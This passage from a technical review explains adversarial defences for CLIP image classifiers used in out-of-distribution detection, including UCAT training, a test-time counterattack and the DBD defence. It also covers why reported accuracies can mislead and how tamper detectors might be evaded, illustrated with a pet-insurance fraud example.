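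Lu and colleagues' training method, UCAT, adds a second term to TeCoA's loss that penalises any difference in evidence between the clean and attacked photographs, across all the training classes. Averaged over 16 datasets, UCAT reached 54.17% accuracy on clean images and 30.58% under AutoAttack at 1/255. TeCoA reached 43.83% and 28.74%, so most of the gain was in clean accuracy. When Lu and colleagues matched only the softmax shares, which discards the common level of the similarities, clean accuracy was about 45%.

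UCAT might therefore suit detectors that use the largest similarity directly, such as the one that did much better than MCM on bird species in De la Jara and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues found that, under attack, the uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better with UCAT than with earlier training methods. However, a misclassified ID image is still ID, so this doesn't test OOD detection.

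### Counterattacking the image

Test-time defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack adds a defensive perturbation to the uploaded image to move the image's vector as far as possible from its current position. The reasoning is that an attack has put the vector in a bad position, so moving it away should help. The default uses two PGD steps at 4/255.

The counterattack has nearly the same objective as Away From Start, the attack that Inkawhich and colleagues used to make ID images look OOD, so it can do harm on a clean photograph. To limit this, the defence first adds random noise and measures the drift, which is the distance the vector moves divided by its original length. It counterattacks only if the drift is below 0.2, because Xing and colleagues found that attacked images drift unusually little under small amounts of noise, which they call false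 stability.

The counterattack raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17% under PGD at 1/255, and lowered average clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. TeCoA reached 26.54% under the same attack and 40.25% on clean images. Adding random noise alone gave 3.86%. On Pets, accuracy under attack was 57.87% with the counterattack.

The defence works less well against larger perturbations and on other architectures. At 4/255, with five steps, the average was 20.63%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.69% to 34.00%. Liu and colleagues tested it at 4/255 on ten datasets, nine of which Xing and colleagues had also used, and got 27.2% on ViT-B/32 but only 12.5% on ViT-B/16.

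Among hardened encoders, the counterattack helps FARE much more than TeCoA. FARE's average at 1/255 rose from 20.00% to 33.85%, and TeCoA's from 26.54% to 29.06%. Xing and colleagues explain that hardened encoders are less sensitive, so an image's vector is harder for both the attacker and the defender to move. FARE keeps more of the original sensitivity.

For MCM, the effect of a counterattack would depend on the image:

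- An attacked lorry that scores as a boxer would probably lose some of its lead, since moving away from "boxer" in any direction tends to shrink it. The detector would then be more likely to reject it, as it should.
- A clean pug that happens to drift less than 0.2 would go through a mild form of Away From Start and might fall below the threshold. The ten-point loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet with only two steps suggests that many clean photographs get this treatment.
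- An attacked pug that already scores too low might recover, but only if the counterattack happens to move it back towards "pug" and not towards some other low-scoring region.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but did not know that the defender would run a counterattack. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks got around test-time defences, and they describe such an attack against their own defence. It replaces the counterattack with a single approximate step and computes gradients through that step. They say this attack may break the defence but report no results for it.

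### When the attack contains the answer

With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' defence correctly classified 71.1% of clean photographs and 97.7% of photographs attacked with PGD at 4/255, which seems implausible because attacks should lower accuracy.

Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD) makes 31 altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping, compressing, blurring or adding noise. It keeps the 16 copies with the most confident predictions and averages the directions in which their vectors moved from the original image's vector. The copies' vectors scatter in different directions if the image is clean, but tend to move the same way if it was attacked, because the alterations damage the perturbation and let the vector move back towards its position before the attack. DBD then moves the image's vector along this shared direction, 2.5 times as far as the copies moved on average.

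The extra distance explains how the accuracy can exceed 71.1%. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean pug for a boxer, with "pug" trailing "boxer" by 0.01. The attacker's PGD uses the true label, so it pushes the image further from "pug" and widens the gap to 0.10. The altered copies narrow the gap to 0.05. DBD moves 2.5 times as far as the copies did, which puts "pug" ahead by 0.025. CLIP now classifies the image correctly because the attacker used the true label to choose which way to push.

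Liu and colleagues tested this by using PGD to attack CLIP's own prediction instead of the true label. The table gives accuracy with ViT-B/16. The true-label figures in the last row are averages of the six separate results.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean images | DBD, attack uses the true label | DBD, attack uses CLIP's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.3% | 97.1% | 88.6% |
| Flowers | 73.0% | 97.5% | 72.3% |
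| Aircraft | 27.2% | 71.9% | 26.3% |
| Textures | 53.2% | 92.3% | 53.1% |
| Average of six datasets | 67.5% | 92.4% | 66.8% |

The surplus disappears in the last column. On Aircraft, CLIP recognises only about a quarter of the aircraft models, and DBD reaches 71.9% only when the perturbation reveals the correct label. The 66.8% is still a good result, since undefended CLIP gets 2.9% under the same attack. It is a fairer estimate of how well DBD could protect a user, because most attackers have no reason to reveal the correct class.

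Accuracy under attack doesn't show how DBD would affect OOD detection, because an OOD image has no correct class for the perturbation to reveal. The perturbation may instead reveal whether the image is OOD. An attacker who wants a lorry accepted pushes it towards the pets, so DBD would push it away from them, possibly further than the clean lorry was. An attacker who wants a pug rejected pushes it away from the pets, so DBD would raise its score. If a researcher perturbed every OOD image to raise its score and every ID image to lower it, as Mirzaei and Mathis did, DBD could then reach a higher AUROC under attack than on clean images. That result would reflect the researcher's knowledge of which images were OOD, just as the 97.7% reflects knowledge of the labels.

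DBD's entropy filter may also hurt detection even without an attacker. It keeps the copies whose predictions have the lowest entropy, meaning that the softmax concentrates on few names, and MCM uses almost the same quantity to decide that an image is ID. Given a clean image of a lorry and a list of pet breeds, the filter would keep the copies that look most like some breed, which would raise the lorry's score. The scores of real pets would rise too, so the net effect on AUROC is uncertain.

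Liu and colleagues report results on "ImageNet-OOD" datasets, which are ImageNet itself and four variants with changes in style or difficulty. The images all show ImageNet classes, so they are ID when the class list is the ImageNet names, and the results are not evidence about OOD detection.

As in the counterattack tests, the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence. Liu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because CLIP's weights are public and an operator can keep a test-time defence private. The assumption fails if an attacker guesses the defence. The attacker could then include random crops, blurring and compression in the search, so that the perturbation still works after the defence alters the image.

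### Spotting tampered images

Both defences include a way to detect perturbed images. The counterattack uses the drift under random noise, and DBD uses how consistently the altered copies move in the same direction, which Liu and colleagues call the DB-score. In addition to computing its MCM score, a pet recogniser could use either number to flag an upload as tampered with.

On ImageNet, with PGD at 4/255 and ViT-B/32, the DB-scores of clean and attacked images form two clearly distinct peaks. Liu and colleagues apply a stronger correction to the vector only when the score is above 0.8. Compared with correcting every image, this raised average clean accuracy from 58.9% to 61.2%, while accuracy under attack fell only from 92.1% to 91.7%. The threshold must therefore put most images in the right group.

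False stability is a weaker signal. When Xing and colleagues raised the drift threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, average accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 39.17% to 44.52%, but clean accuracy fell from 59.75% to 47.75%. Many clean and attacked images must therefore have drifts between those two values. At a threshold of 0.05, the defence ignored nearly all attacked images, and accuracy under attack was 4.56%. Xing and colleagues' theoretical argument for why attacked images drift less is only approximate, and they note that earlier work found attacked images more sensitive to small noise.

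Both signals come from attacks on classification. A perturbation that raises MCM or moves the vector away from its start might produce different signals. For example, Away From Start moves the vector as far as possible from the original, and these results don't show whether the vector is unusually stable there.

An attacker who knows about the check can also try to evade it. The drift is a smooth function of the pixels, so the attacker can add a term to the search that keeps the drift above 0.2 while the detection score rises. This uses some of the perturbation budget, and experiments are needed to measure how much. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response profiles and other CLIP-based detectors of tampered images also need to be judged by how well they withstand an attacker who knows how they work.

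Even a perfect tampering detector would solve only part of the problem. If the pet insurer sends every flagged photograph to a clerk, the fraudster's claim with the perturbed lorry is no longer paid without review. But the saboteur's perturbed pugs also go to the clerk, which is what the saboteur wanted. To stop the saboteur, the encoder or the test-time correction has to bring the perturbed pug's score back above the threshold, so that the system still accepts it as a pug.
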